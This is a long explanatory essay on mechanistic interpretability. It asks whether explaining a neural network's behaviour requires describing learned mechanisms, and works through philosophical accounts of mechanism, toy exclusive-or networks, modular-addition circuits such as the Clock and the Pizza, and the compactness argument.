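# Does explaining a neural network's behaviour require mechanisms between its architecture and its performance?

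## Architecture, learned structure and behaviour

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple, connected arithmetic units. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers choose how the units are arranged, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers until the network does some task well, such as labelling photographs or continuing a piece of text. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network does the task. Its makers know the design completely and can record every output, but they often cannot explain how the design and the trained numbers together produce those outputs.

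Training organises a network's parameters, and this organisation lies between the network's architecture and its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. The word "mechanism" ties the field to an older discussion in the philosophy of science, in which authors who studied biology and neuroscience worked out what a mechanistic explanation has to contain. Whether an explanation of a network's behaviour must describe the learned organisation, and in what terms, is disputed. The dispute is partly about facts about networks and partly a result of "explain" and "level" having several uses that are easy to confuse.

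### Units, weights and training

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The function's output is the unit's activation on that input. Units are arranged in layers, each of which receives the activations of the layer before it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

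A network's architecture is its design before training, meaning its units, layers and connections but not the learned values of its weights. Training usually starts from random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares the weights to a compiled program and the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. In this comparison, learned structure is whatever organisation the program has. Behaviour is the whole network's outputs over a stated range of inputs, and performance is how well the network does on a task.

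Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, also have several attention heads in each layer. A head works on a sequence of positions, roughly one per word. For each position, it computes how much to draw on each of the other positions it has access to, then brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. The architecture fixes the number of heads and the form of their arithmetic, but which words a head draws on and what information it takes from them depend on the learned weights.

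### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network without a hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, cannot compute it. In any such network, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), but for exclusive-or these totals are 0 and 2. The programming exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* shows that the network's least-squares fit outputs 0.5 on every input.

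Adding one hidden layer removes the obstacle. An example is an architecture with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output that is a weighted sum of the hidden activations. Its nine adjustable numbers are four weights and two biases for the hidden layer, and two weights and one bias for the output. Here are two ways to set them.

Network A: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2.

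Network B: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2.

(Both settings are hand-picked so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. A training run would give untidier numbers.)

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

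The two networks have the same output columns but different hidden columns. In network A, the first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, and the second gives the amount by which that count exceeds one, or zero if it doesn't. The output is the count minus twice the excess, so it is zero when both inputs are on. Network B computes differences instead of a count. Its first hidden unit gives the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and its second gives the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. At most one of these is above zero, so the output, which is their sum, equals the size of the difference between the inputs.

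The two networks give different outputs for (0.5, 0.5), an input that is not in the table. In A the count is 1 and the excess is 0, so the output is 1. In B neither input exceeds the other, so the output is 0. Neither output is a mistake, because exclusive-or is not defined for inputs of one half. Someone who knew what the hidden units do could predict both outputs, but someone who had only the wiring diagram and the four correct answers could not tell which network gives which.

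Testing more inputs would have been enough to tell A from B, but it would not always reveal how a network works. If B instead had h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 1) and y = 2h1 + h2 − 1, its outputs would be exactly the same for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1, although its second hidden unit would do a different job. Williams and colleagues note that a common motivation for looking inside real networks is that a task usually has many possible solutions, so success at it does not show which one a network uses.

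Researchers study a network's internal workings mainly by intervening on them. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. With its second hidden unit ablated, network A only counts the 1s in the input, so its output at (1,1) becomes 2 and the other three answers stay correct. Ablating the second hidden unit of network B makes the answer at (0,1) wrong instead. Patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input. If each network runs on (0,0) but its second hidden unit is given the activation it had on (0,1), B's output changes from 0 to 1. A's output does not change, since its second hidden unit is at zero on both inputs. These interventions distinguish the networks using only the four inputs on which their outputs agree.

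Different weights can produce the same organisation. Doubling both weights leading into the first hidden unit of A and halving the weight leading out of it leaves the output the same on every input, so infinitely many settings of the nine numbers give a network that counts and cancels in the way A does. The description "it counts the inputs and cancels the excess" is at an intermediate level, coarser than the individual weights and finer than the behaviour of the whole network.

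### What makes something a mechanism

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Much of the later philosophical discussion starts from this definition. Their main example is the synapse, where one nerve cell releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and so change its voltage. Entities here include the molecules and receptors, and activities include diffusing and binding. In a diagram of the stages as A→B→C, the arrows represent activities, and if nobody can specify the activity an arrow represents, the explanation has a gap. The paper covers only molecular biology and neurobiology, and leaves open whether the analysis extends to cognitive mechanisms.

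Later definitions of a mechanism are less strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out a "minimal" version that the philosopher Stuart Glennan and others have settled on, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. This version drops the requirement of regularity, as well as the requirement in some earlier accounts that one be able to alter each part's working independently of the rest. It also drops Glennan's own requirement from 1996 that one should in principle be able to take a part out and study it in another setting. The parts may be spread out, without clear boundaries in space. A neural network easily meets this definition, so calling it a mechanism does not imply that it has neatly separated parts.

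Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* summarises Craver's 2007 criterion of mutual manipulability, by which something is a working part if one can change what the whole does by intervening on the part, and change what the part does by intervening on the whole. In a neural network, ablating a hidden unit is an intervention on the part, and changing the network's input while observing the unit's activation is an intervention on the whole. Povich and Craver treat the test as sufficient but not necessary. The walls around an engine's pistons do not change as it runs, and one can disable a redundant part without affecting the whole, yet both can be components. Because networks can also have redundant parts, an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that a unit has no role.

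A stricter philosopher might object that a network is not a mechanism because it is mathematics. Ordinary computers run networks as operations on large arrays of numbers, and no physical object in the machine corresponds to a hidden unit. Rabiza replies that an account of a network's functional parts is a mechanism sketch, a mechanistic explanation that deliberately leaves out the physical details. He notes that philosophers already treat a Turing machine, which is abstract, as having parts with functions. This seems enough for questions about a network's outputs, because ablating the second hidden unit of network A has the same effect on any hardware that does the arithmetic correctly.

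A mechanistic explanation shows how the organised causal interaction of a system's parts produces a phenomenon. Philosophers usually contrast it with a phenomenal model, which describes a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal causal structure. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue only restates the effect. Using the truth table of exclusive-or to explain network A's outputs has the same fault. Kaplan and Craver's criterion, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to components, activities or organisation in the actual mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. This requires only some detail about the mechanism, though critics have often read it as a demand for as much as possible.

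If "explanation" means this kind of explanation, then by definition it must cite something inside the network, but that could be the architecture rather than anything learned. The architecture explains some things well, such as why both networks can compute exclusive-or while a network without a hidden layer cannot. But it cannot explain why A and B differ at (0.5, 0.5), because they have the same architecture.

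### How a network works and how it arose

If a training run had produced network A, there would be two explanations for why it outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5), which can both be correct but can't replace each other. The first describes the hidden units, where the count is 1 and there is no excess to cancel. The second describes the training run. The examples contained only zeros and ones, so nothing in them penalised an output of 1 at (0.5, 0.5), and from the run's starting weights the updates led to A's setting rather than B's.

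The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew this distinction in 1984, calling an explanation etiological if it gives a phenomenon's causal history and constitutive if it gives the internal causal structure that underlies it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a balloon expands because someone heated it, and also because its molecules move faster and press harder on the skin. Historical explanations can be short. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even without an account of what happens in the cells, and similarly "it was trained on thousands of examples like this one" may be a good explanation of why a network behaves a certain way. Misunderstandings arise when one person asks how a network does something, another replies with how it came to do it, and each thinks the other is evading the question.

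### Two meanings of "level"

The intermediate level in the exclusive-or example is defined by how coarse the description is. Philosophers and cognitive scientists also use "level" in two more specific senses, and Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024) warn in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science* of a considerable danger of equivocation. In *Levels*, Craver suggests asking what kinds of item are on the levels and what makes one item higher than another whenever someone speaks of levels.

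Levels of mechanism relate wholes to their working parts. Something is at a lower level than a whole if it is a part of that whole and its activity contributes to what the whole does. This ordering is local, so, as Povich and Craver remark, a horse and a hippocampus (a brain structure) can be ranked relative to each other only if they belong to one mechanism and are related as whole and part. The layers of a network are not levels in this sense, although people speak of "higher" layers. A later layer follows an earlier one in the causal sequence, as one visual area of the brain lies downstream of another, but the earlier layer is not a part of the later one.

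The neuroscientist David Marr used the word "level" differently in 1982, in an account of explanation that Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* calls the most influential in cognitive science. Marr's levels are three ways to describe the same system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals, adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or a silicon chip. The levels are not parts of one another, so the carrying procedure is not a component of the addition.

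He and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. That a model completes sentences grammatically is a computational claim; that it first locates the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then fits the verb to it, is an algorithmic one; that a particular set of neurons encodes singular and plural is a claim about implementation. Networks A and B are alike at the computational level, so long as the inputs are zeros and ones, and have different algorithms. (The scheme fits networks a little awkwardly at the bottom, where "implementation" can mean the units and attention heads, as it does for He and colleagues, or the processor that runs them.)

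Researchers can describe what lies between a network's architecture and its performance in two ways. They can identify a working part, such as a group of units, and explain what it contributes, which places it at a lower level of mechanism than the whole. Or they can state the algorithm that the whole network follows without specifying where each step takes place. Even if they find the algorithm, they may not find a separate part for every step.

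A neural network may also have no parts of intermediate size. Povich and Craver write that all mechanisms have interacting parts, but not all have intermediate levels of organisation. Their example is a regular network of simple nodes, in which no cluster of nodes interact more strongly with each other than with the nodes around them. Before training, the hidden units of a simple network are alike in design, and none is assigned a special task. Establishing whether training sorts them into groups with their own tasks requires examining trained networks.

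### Three claims and four views

The claim that explaining a neural network's behaviour requires mechanisms between its architecture and its performance can mean three things. The weakest version is that an explanation must cite learned structure, because the design, the training procedure and a record of the outputs are not enough. A stronger version is that the explanation must also describe this structure at a coarser level than individual weights and units. The strongest adds that this coarser description must name parts with distinct roles.

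One can accept the weaker claims without accepting the stronger ones. Someone who holds that the full list of weights and the arithmetic are already a complete mechanism agrees that learned structure matters but denies that a coarser description is necessary. Someone else may want a coarser description but no inventory of parts. The exclusive-or networks show what that could look like. In each network, the two hidden activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Network A maps (0,1) and (1,0), the two inputs whose answer is 1, to the same point. Network B maps (0,0) and (1,1), the two inputs whose answer is 0, to the same point. This is a real difference in internal organisation, and one can describe it without assigning a function to either hidden unit. The description saves little effort here because there are only two units. In a language model with billions of weights,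 the choice between an inventory of parts and a description of the whole pattern greatly affects what researchers look for and how they would know that they had found it.

There are four views on this question. The first is that an explanation has to identify the parts that training formed and show how they work together to produce the behaviour. The second is that the architecture, training data and training objective already explain most of what is worth explaining, so searching for inner parts is seldom necessary. People who hold the third view accept that learned structure matters, but they look for it in patterns across the whole network, such as the geometry of its activations, and doubt that these patterns break up into parts with separate roles. The fourth is that the right level of description depends on what someone wants to know. For example, the truth table is enough for someone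 who will only give network A zeros and ones, but someone whose inputs may come from a faulty sensor that sometimes reads 0.5 needs to know about the count.

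## The case that learned mechanisms are required

In the late 1980s psychologists began training networks on tasks such as reading words aloud, and some of these networks reproduced people's results in surprising detail. The psychologist Michael McCloskey objected in a 1991 paper, *Networks and Theories*, that a network of this kind is not yet a theory of what people do. One of his examples was Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's network, which had learned to pronounce English words. Its designers could describe its units, training and results, but they could not explain in any detail what it had learned about spelling and sound, or how it used that to pronounce a particular word. A theory of reading has to explain both. McCloskey still saw a use for such networks, and compared them to animal models in biology, simpler systems that researchers study on the way to a theory.

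McCloskey was writing about the human mind, so there was also the doubt that people might do the task differently from the network. That doubt disappears when the goal is to explain the network itself. His objection still applies, because even a perfect copy of a network would reproduce its behaviour without explaining it.

### From untested inputs to learned organisation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give practical reasons for looking inside neural networks. They begin with what societies ask of AI systems whose mistakes are harmful. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the human overseers of a high-risk system are expected to understand its capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene in its operation. Testing helps, but nobody can try a network on every input it might receive, so a system that has passed all its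 tests may still fail in an unforeseen way.

Explainable AI is the field that builds tools for making the decisions of opaque systems understandable. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a single classification to show which features of the input mattered most. Counterfactual methods tell a rejected loan applicant which changes to the application would have led to approval. Kästner and Crook think these tools do their own jobs well. But they argue that each tool provides only one kind of information, as an EEG measures electrical potentials but not the brain's anatomy, and that a collection of such results doesn't show how the network as a whole turns inputs into outputs.

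Kästner and Crook conclude that using a network safely requires a description of its functional organisation, meaning the components that matter and how they work together. Programmers choose the network's architecture (its layers and connections), its measure of error and its learning algorithm, and can look all of these up. But the functional organisation forms during training, so researchers have to discover it, much as biologists discover how an organism works. They divide the behaviour into sub-tasks (decomposition), assign each sub-task to a part of the network (localisation) and, where they can, rebuild the behaviour from the parts as a check (recomposition). Kästner and Crook count circuits and distributed patterns of activation as parts, as well as units and layers. Chris Olah and his colleagues have carried out all three steps for a group of units that detects curves in an image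 classifier.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the value of understanding a network's learned mechanisms with CLIP, a network that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the important regions of the picture would have highlighted the label without explaining why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network's units found some that respond both to pictures and to written words. According to Kästner and Crook, no one could have foreseen the mistake from ordinary reliability testing, but anyone who knows about these units can easily explain and predict it.

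The example is good evidence that inner structure can explain a failure, but weaker evidence that only inner structure can. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and many images on the internet contain writing, so someone might have guessed without examining the network that written words would affect its output. But that guess would not have told them whether the word and the picture act through the same units, which an engineer needs to know to remove the fault.

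Tests cannot cover every input, but knowledge of the mechanism may not either. Researchers also work out a mechanism by running the network on inputs, and their account may hold only for inputs like the ones they tried. One can check the arithmetic of the exclusive-or networks for any input, but nobody understands a large network well enough to do the same. Kästner and Crook accept that knowing a mechanism will not let one predict everything a system does in a particular social setting, but they claim that this knowledge generalises better than the results of separate tools. They also allow that finding the mechanism may not be worth the labour where little is at stake. Learned mechanisms are therefore necessary for someone who has to rely on a network in situations nobody has tried, which is a narrower claim than that every explanation of a network must include one.

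Rabiza reaches a similar position through what-if questions. He draws on an account of causation in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore say what the network would have done with an altered input or a missing part. Mechanisms also have parts within parts, and Rabiza thinks this lets one investigation serve several audiences, giving fine detail to a developer looking for a bug and an outline to a user.

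He claims less than Kästner and Crook do, only that a search for mechanisms can find things that other tools miss. He also says that breaking a model down into the functions of its parts does not guarantee an understanding of the high-level rules that the whole system follows. This is a difficulty for the strongest version of the claim, which holds that an explanation has to name parts with distinct roles, because a researcher could know the parts well and still be unable to state the algorithm.

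### Explanations already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a trained network already contains explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their argument is based on compression. An equation and the starting conditions can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions because the motion is regular. A network that does well on new examples must have learned some of the regularities in its training data, whereas a network trained on randomised data may memorise it but has nothing general to learn. They conclude that a network that generalises has internal structure, which a good explanation should expose.

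They call the ideal description of this structure, for a given range of inputs, the network's "ur-explanation", and use it to distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. "Take the difference between the two inputs" gives the same answers as network A on all four exclusive-or inputs, so it is behaviourally faithful on those inputs. It fails the explanatory standard because A's hidden units count instead of taking a difference.

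An explanation is something a person can state and grasp, so a network doesn't contain one merely because something inside it produces its results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is compressed but doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents. The argument from compression supports the view that a network which generalises has some internal regularity to find, but it doesn't show that people could understand that regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address that question with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they concede that some networks rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

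All of these arguments would be stronger with an example of a network whose design and performance researchers knew before they discovered how it worked internally. Small networks that do arithmetic have provided several such examples.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the possible pairs for addition modulo 113, then worked out how it answered the rest. The network places the numbers on circles and adds angles instead of dividing.

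A modulus of 7 is small enough to follow by hand. Put the numbers 0 to 6 at equal steps round a circle of radius 1, so that each step is w = 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. The number a then has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). For 5 these are −0.223 and −0.975, and for 4 they are −0.901 and −0.434. The usual rules for adding angles turn these four numbers into the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

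sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

The point (−0.223, 0.975) represents the number 2. Subtracting 7 was unnecessary because moving nine places around a circle of seven ends at the same point as moving two.

The network then has to pick an answer, so it gives every candidate c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any one candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so a weighted sum of the two coordinates is all that the output layer has to compute. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. On this circle the neighbouring numbers 1 and 3 are not far behind, at 0.62. More circles help. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers lie k steps apart instead of one (replace w by kw in the formulas), so the right answer has different neighbours each time. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 at three frequencies:

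| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They found directions in the hidden layer's activations that vary as cos(kw(a + b)) and sin(kw(a + b)), as the method requires. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the output scores. When they replaced the network's scores with this sum, the error on unseen pairs fell. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while ablating all the others improved it slightly.

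The same network was learning the circular method before its performance showed it. It answered its training pairs perfectly early on but did badly on unseen pairs until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only its five key frequencies, and this improved steadily before the jump. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built up the circular method. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply only as training removed the memorised answers.

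Someone who knew only the network's architecture and test scores would have missed most of this. The way the network arrived at its answers was changing, while the architecture, the data, the training procedure and the answers on the training pairs stayed the same.

### A second method

Later the same year Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can also do modular addition another way. They named Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers as points on circles. The Clock then multiplies the points' coordinates, as in the equations above, while the Pizza averages the two points.

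The midpoint of 5 and 4 on the first circle is (−0.562, −0.704), which lies inside the circle, 0.90 from the centre, at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9, which is the direction of the number 2. The pair 0 and 2 has the same answer, and its midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 51.4 degrees. Doubling 51.4 also gives 102.9. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle gives the same direction for both ends of that line.

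A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs. For a midpoint (x, y), the quantities |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 roughly give the coordinates of a point in the doubled direction. In the example they are −0.14 and 0.79, a direction of about 100 degrees, and the number nearest that direction is 2. Two ReLU units can produce an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Network B uses the same identity to compute exclusive-or. Zhong and colleagues say that trained networks use more complicated versions of this angle-doubling method.

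Earlier researchers checked that the hidden layer doubles the angle by running it on all possible inputs and examining its outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box. In the older vocabulary of Machamer, Darden and Craver, the explanation had an arrow from input to output but did not specify the activity the arrow stood for. The 2024 paper tries to supply that activity by describing the layer as carrying out numerical integration.

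The two methods give the same answers with different confidence. The Pizza's score is the Clock's multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The pairs (1,1), (5,4), (0,2) and (6,3) all have the answer 2. On the first circle, the Clock scores that answer at 1 for all four pairs, while the Pizza scores it at 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

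Zhong and colleagues' two main networks were both one-layer ReLU transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B learned its attention in the ordinary way and used the Clock. Model A had constant attention, so it always drew equally on both numbers and could not use attention to multiply. It used the Pizza. When the researchers kept only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula then explained more than 99 percent of the variance in Model A's scores, against about 75 percent for the Clock formula. Model A also had three extra circles, spaced to cover the weak spots of the main three. Although this spacing looked purposeful, the extra circles did little. They gave an accuracy of only 16.7 percent on their own, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that they are left over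 from an earlier stage of training.

Model A and Model B had different designs, so this result does not prove that design and performance together fail to determine the mechanism. Someone who thinks that the architecture explains enough could reply that Model A found a method without multiplication because constant attention cannot multiply. A larger experiment partly supports this reply. Zhong and colleagues varied two parts of the design, the proportion of learned to constant attention and the width of the network. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the Clock and those with less tended to use the Pizza, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to the Clock.

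Still, the rule linking attention to method came from sorting trained networks by what they had learned, and it covers a minority of them. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100 percent accuracy, only 34 percent had clearly circular arrangements of the numbers. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for future study. They also report that small changes to the random starting weights can lead networks with the same design to learn different algorithms.

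The argument also requires performance to reveal less than it does. Output scores can distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, even though accuracy cannot. One of Zhong and colleagues' two measures for sorting networks uses only these scores, measuring how much the correct answer's score varies with the distance between the inputs. The full set of scores was therefore enough to show that the networks differed. But to find out that one of them works with midpoints, the researchers had to examine where it places the numbers internally.

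### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a set, and only 10 is in both sets.

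A prime modulus such as 7, 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate sets instead, as the table of scores for 5 + 4 illustrates. On the circle with k = 1, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3. With k = 2 they are 2, 5 and 6, and with k = 3 they are 0, 2 and 4. Each set consists of the right answer, 2, and its neighbours on that circle, and only 2 belongs to all three. The Pizza multiplies the scores on each circle by some positive number, which doesn't change the sets.

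They tested this on transformers and on networks without attention, with one to four layers and with prime and composite moduli. In every architecture, the input to nearly every first-layer unit followed a simple wave of one frequency, and replacing the units with ideal waves did not lower the accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed extra terms. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the remainder theorem would require. The paper reports that one-layer networks without a trainable embedding are an exception, where the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces it to a handful, for reasons that are still unknown.

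*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) unifies the methods geometrically. Each of the two numbers can be represented as an angle on a circle, and the two angles together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. The answer is a point on a single circle. The paper's hypothesis is that the different architectures all approximate the same map from the torus to the circle, but through different intermediate representations.

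This second proposal is hard to assess as a claim about algorithms, because the map it describes is modular addition written in angles. Any network that represents its inputs on circles and gets every answer right must compute that map in some way. The informative findings are that training produces the circles and that the networks then use them in different ways to compute the answer.

McCracken and colleagues' template is more informative, and it does weaken the original argument. If the point was that two networks can learn unrelated algorithms for one task, the Clock and the Pizza are no longer a good example. But the template still describes learned structure. Its overlapping sets can't be inferred from the wiring or from a perfect score on every pair. A lookup table would get the same score, and Nanda and colleagues' network had something like one before it learned anything better.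 Explaining why a network gets unseen pairs right therefore requires at least the template.

McCracken and colleagues grant that the low-level circuits can still be very different, just as two programs for the same search procedure can store their data differently. Damage that leaves only one circle intact will ruin a Pizza network's answers for numbers on opposite sides of that circle, whereas in a Clock network the distance between the numbers should not matter. The template does not predict this difference, so anyone planning to prune or edit the network needs the more detailed account.

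Modular addition therefore supports the two weaker claims well: the explanation has to cite learned structure, and it has to do so at a coarser level than the weights. It gives less support to the claim that the explanation has to name parts. Nanda and colleagues found that most hidden units work at a single frequency, so each frequency's units could be treated as a component. But we can explain why 5 + 4 comes out as 2 without saying which units do what.

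### When the same algorithm turns up again

If networks trained on a task always learned the same algorithm, researchers could predict the algorithm from the task and would have less need to examine each new network. Kästner and Crook welcome this prospect because findings about one language model might then apply to others, which would make the work of obtaining them more worthwhile. In support, they cite Cao and Yamins' contravariance principle, which implies that systems able to do complex tasks efficiently will converge on similar functional solutions. But the more reliable the convergence, the more reason a sceptic has to say that the task and the design already explain the behaviour.

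Early evidence was mixed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) looked for a generalised version of the circular method in networks trained on other group operations, a mathematical family that includes modular addition and combining permutations. McCracken and colleagues recount that a later study of networks trained on permutations found a different method and refuted the claim that the generalised circular method was universal. They now conjecture that all these networks share approximate sets of the kind described above, though they have not tested the groups between modular addition and permutations.

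Curt Tigges and colleagues reported more encouraging results for language models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They tracked the circuits for a few simple language tasks through 300 billion tokens (word pieces) of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the kinds of component behind them appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. The models all belonged to one family, so the result is limited evidence about networks with different designs. It does suggest that the algorithm can be more stable than the set of components that carry it out.

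Work on arithmetic has since extended the pattern to other networks and tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studied a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model had to produce a picture of the answer to a modular sum. In the simplest setting, with one fixed image per number, it also represented the numbers with periodic features and combined them using the rules for adding angles.

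Researchers had studied networks that do modular multiplication and found a dense mixture of all frequencies and no readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 6 leaves the same remainder as 3³, so their product leaves the same remainder as 3⁴, which is 4. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the dense mixture reduces to a few frequencies, and the network turns out to be doing addition on a circle. Researchers who relied on the usual frequency analysis had therefore counted one mechanism as two.

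## The case that design and training explain enough

Nanda and colleagues had to examine a small network's weights and activations closely to discover that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Some researchers think it is better to look for explanations in the choices people make before training, such as the architecture, the data and the measure of error, especially when a network does something harder than arithmetic.

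### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand those lines in deep learning courses. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog. Their argument runs as follows:

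1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
2. A network's architecture, objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and learning rule have a compact description.
3. What a network learns comes mostly from the world, and much of the world has no compact description.
4. So people can best understand a network that does a complicated task through its architecture, objective and learning rule.

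They report that people who build networks feel that understanding needs compactness, but they don't try to prove it, and they allow that someone may find a way to reason about systems that aren't compact. Their practical reason for wanting a compact description is that someone who understands the training code can adapt it to new problems, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use outside the task it already does.

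Lillicrap and Kording use two games to show what they mean by compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Even if we count only plausible games, with about 800 moves and 100 options per move, Go has 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and a rule that excluded half would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Lillicrap and Kording also think that the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest.

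People have spent a long time trying to put good Go play into books, largely without success, which suggests that no short rule captures it. The number of possible games is weak evidence for this, because a game can have a short winning rule however many ways it can be played. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Large heaps allow an astronomical number of games, but the winning rule is short: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column.

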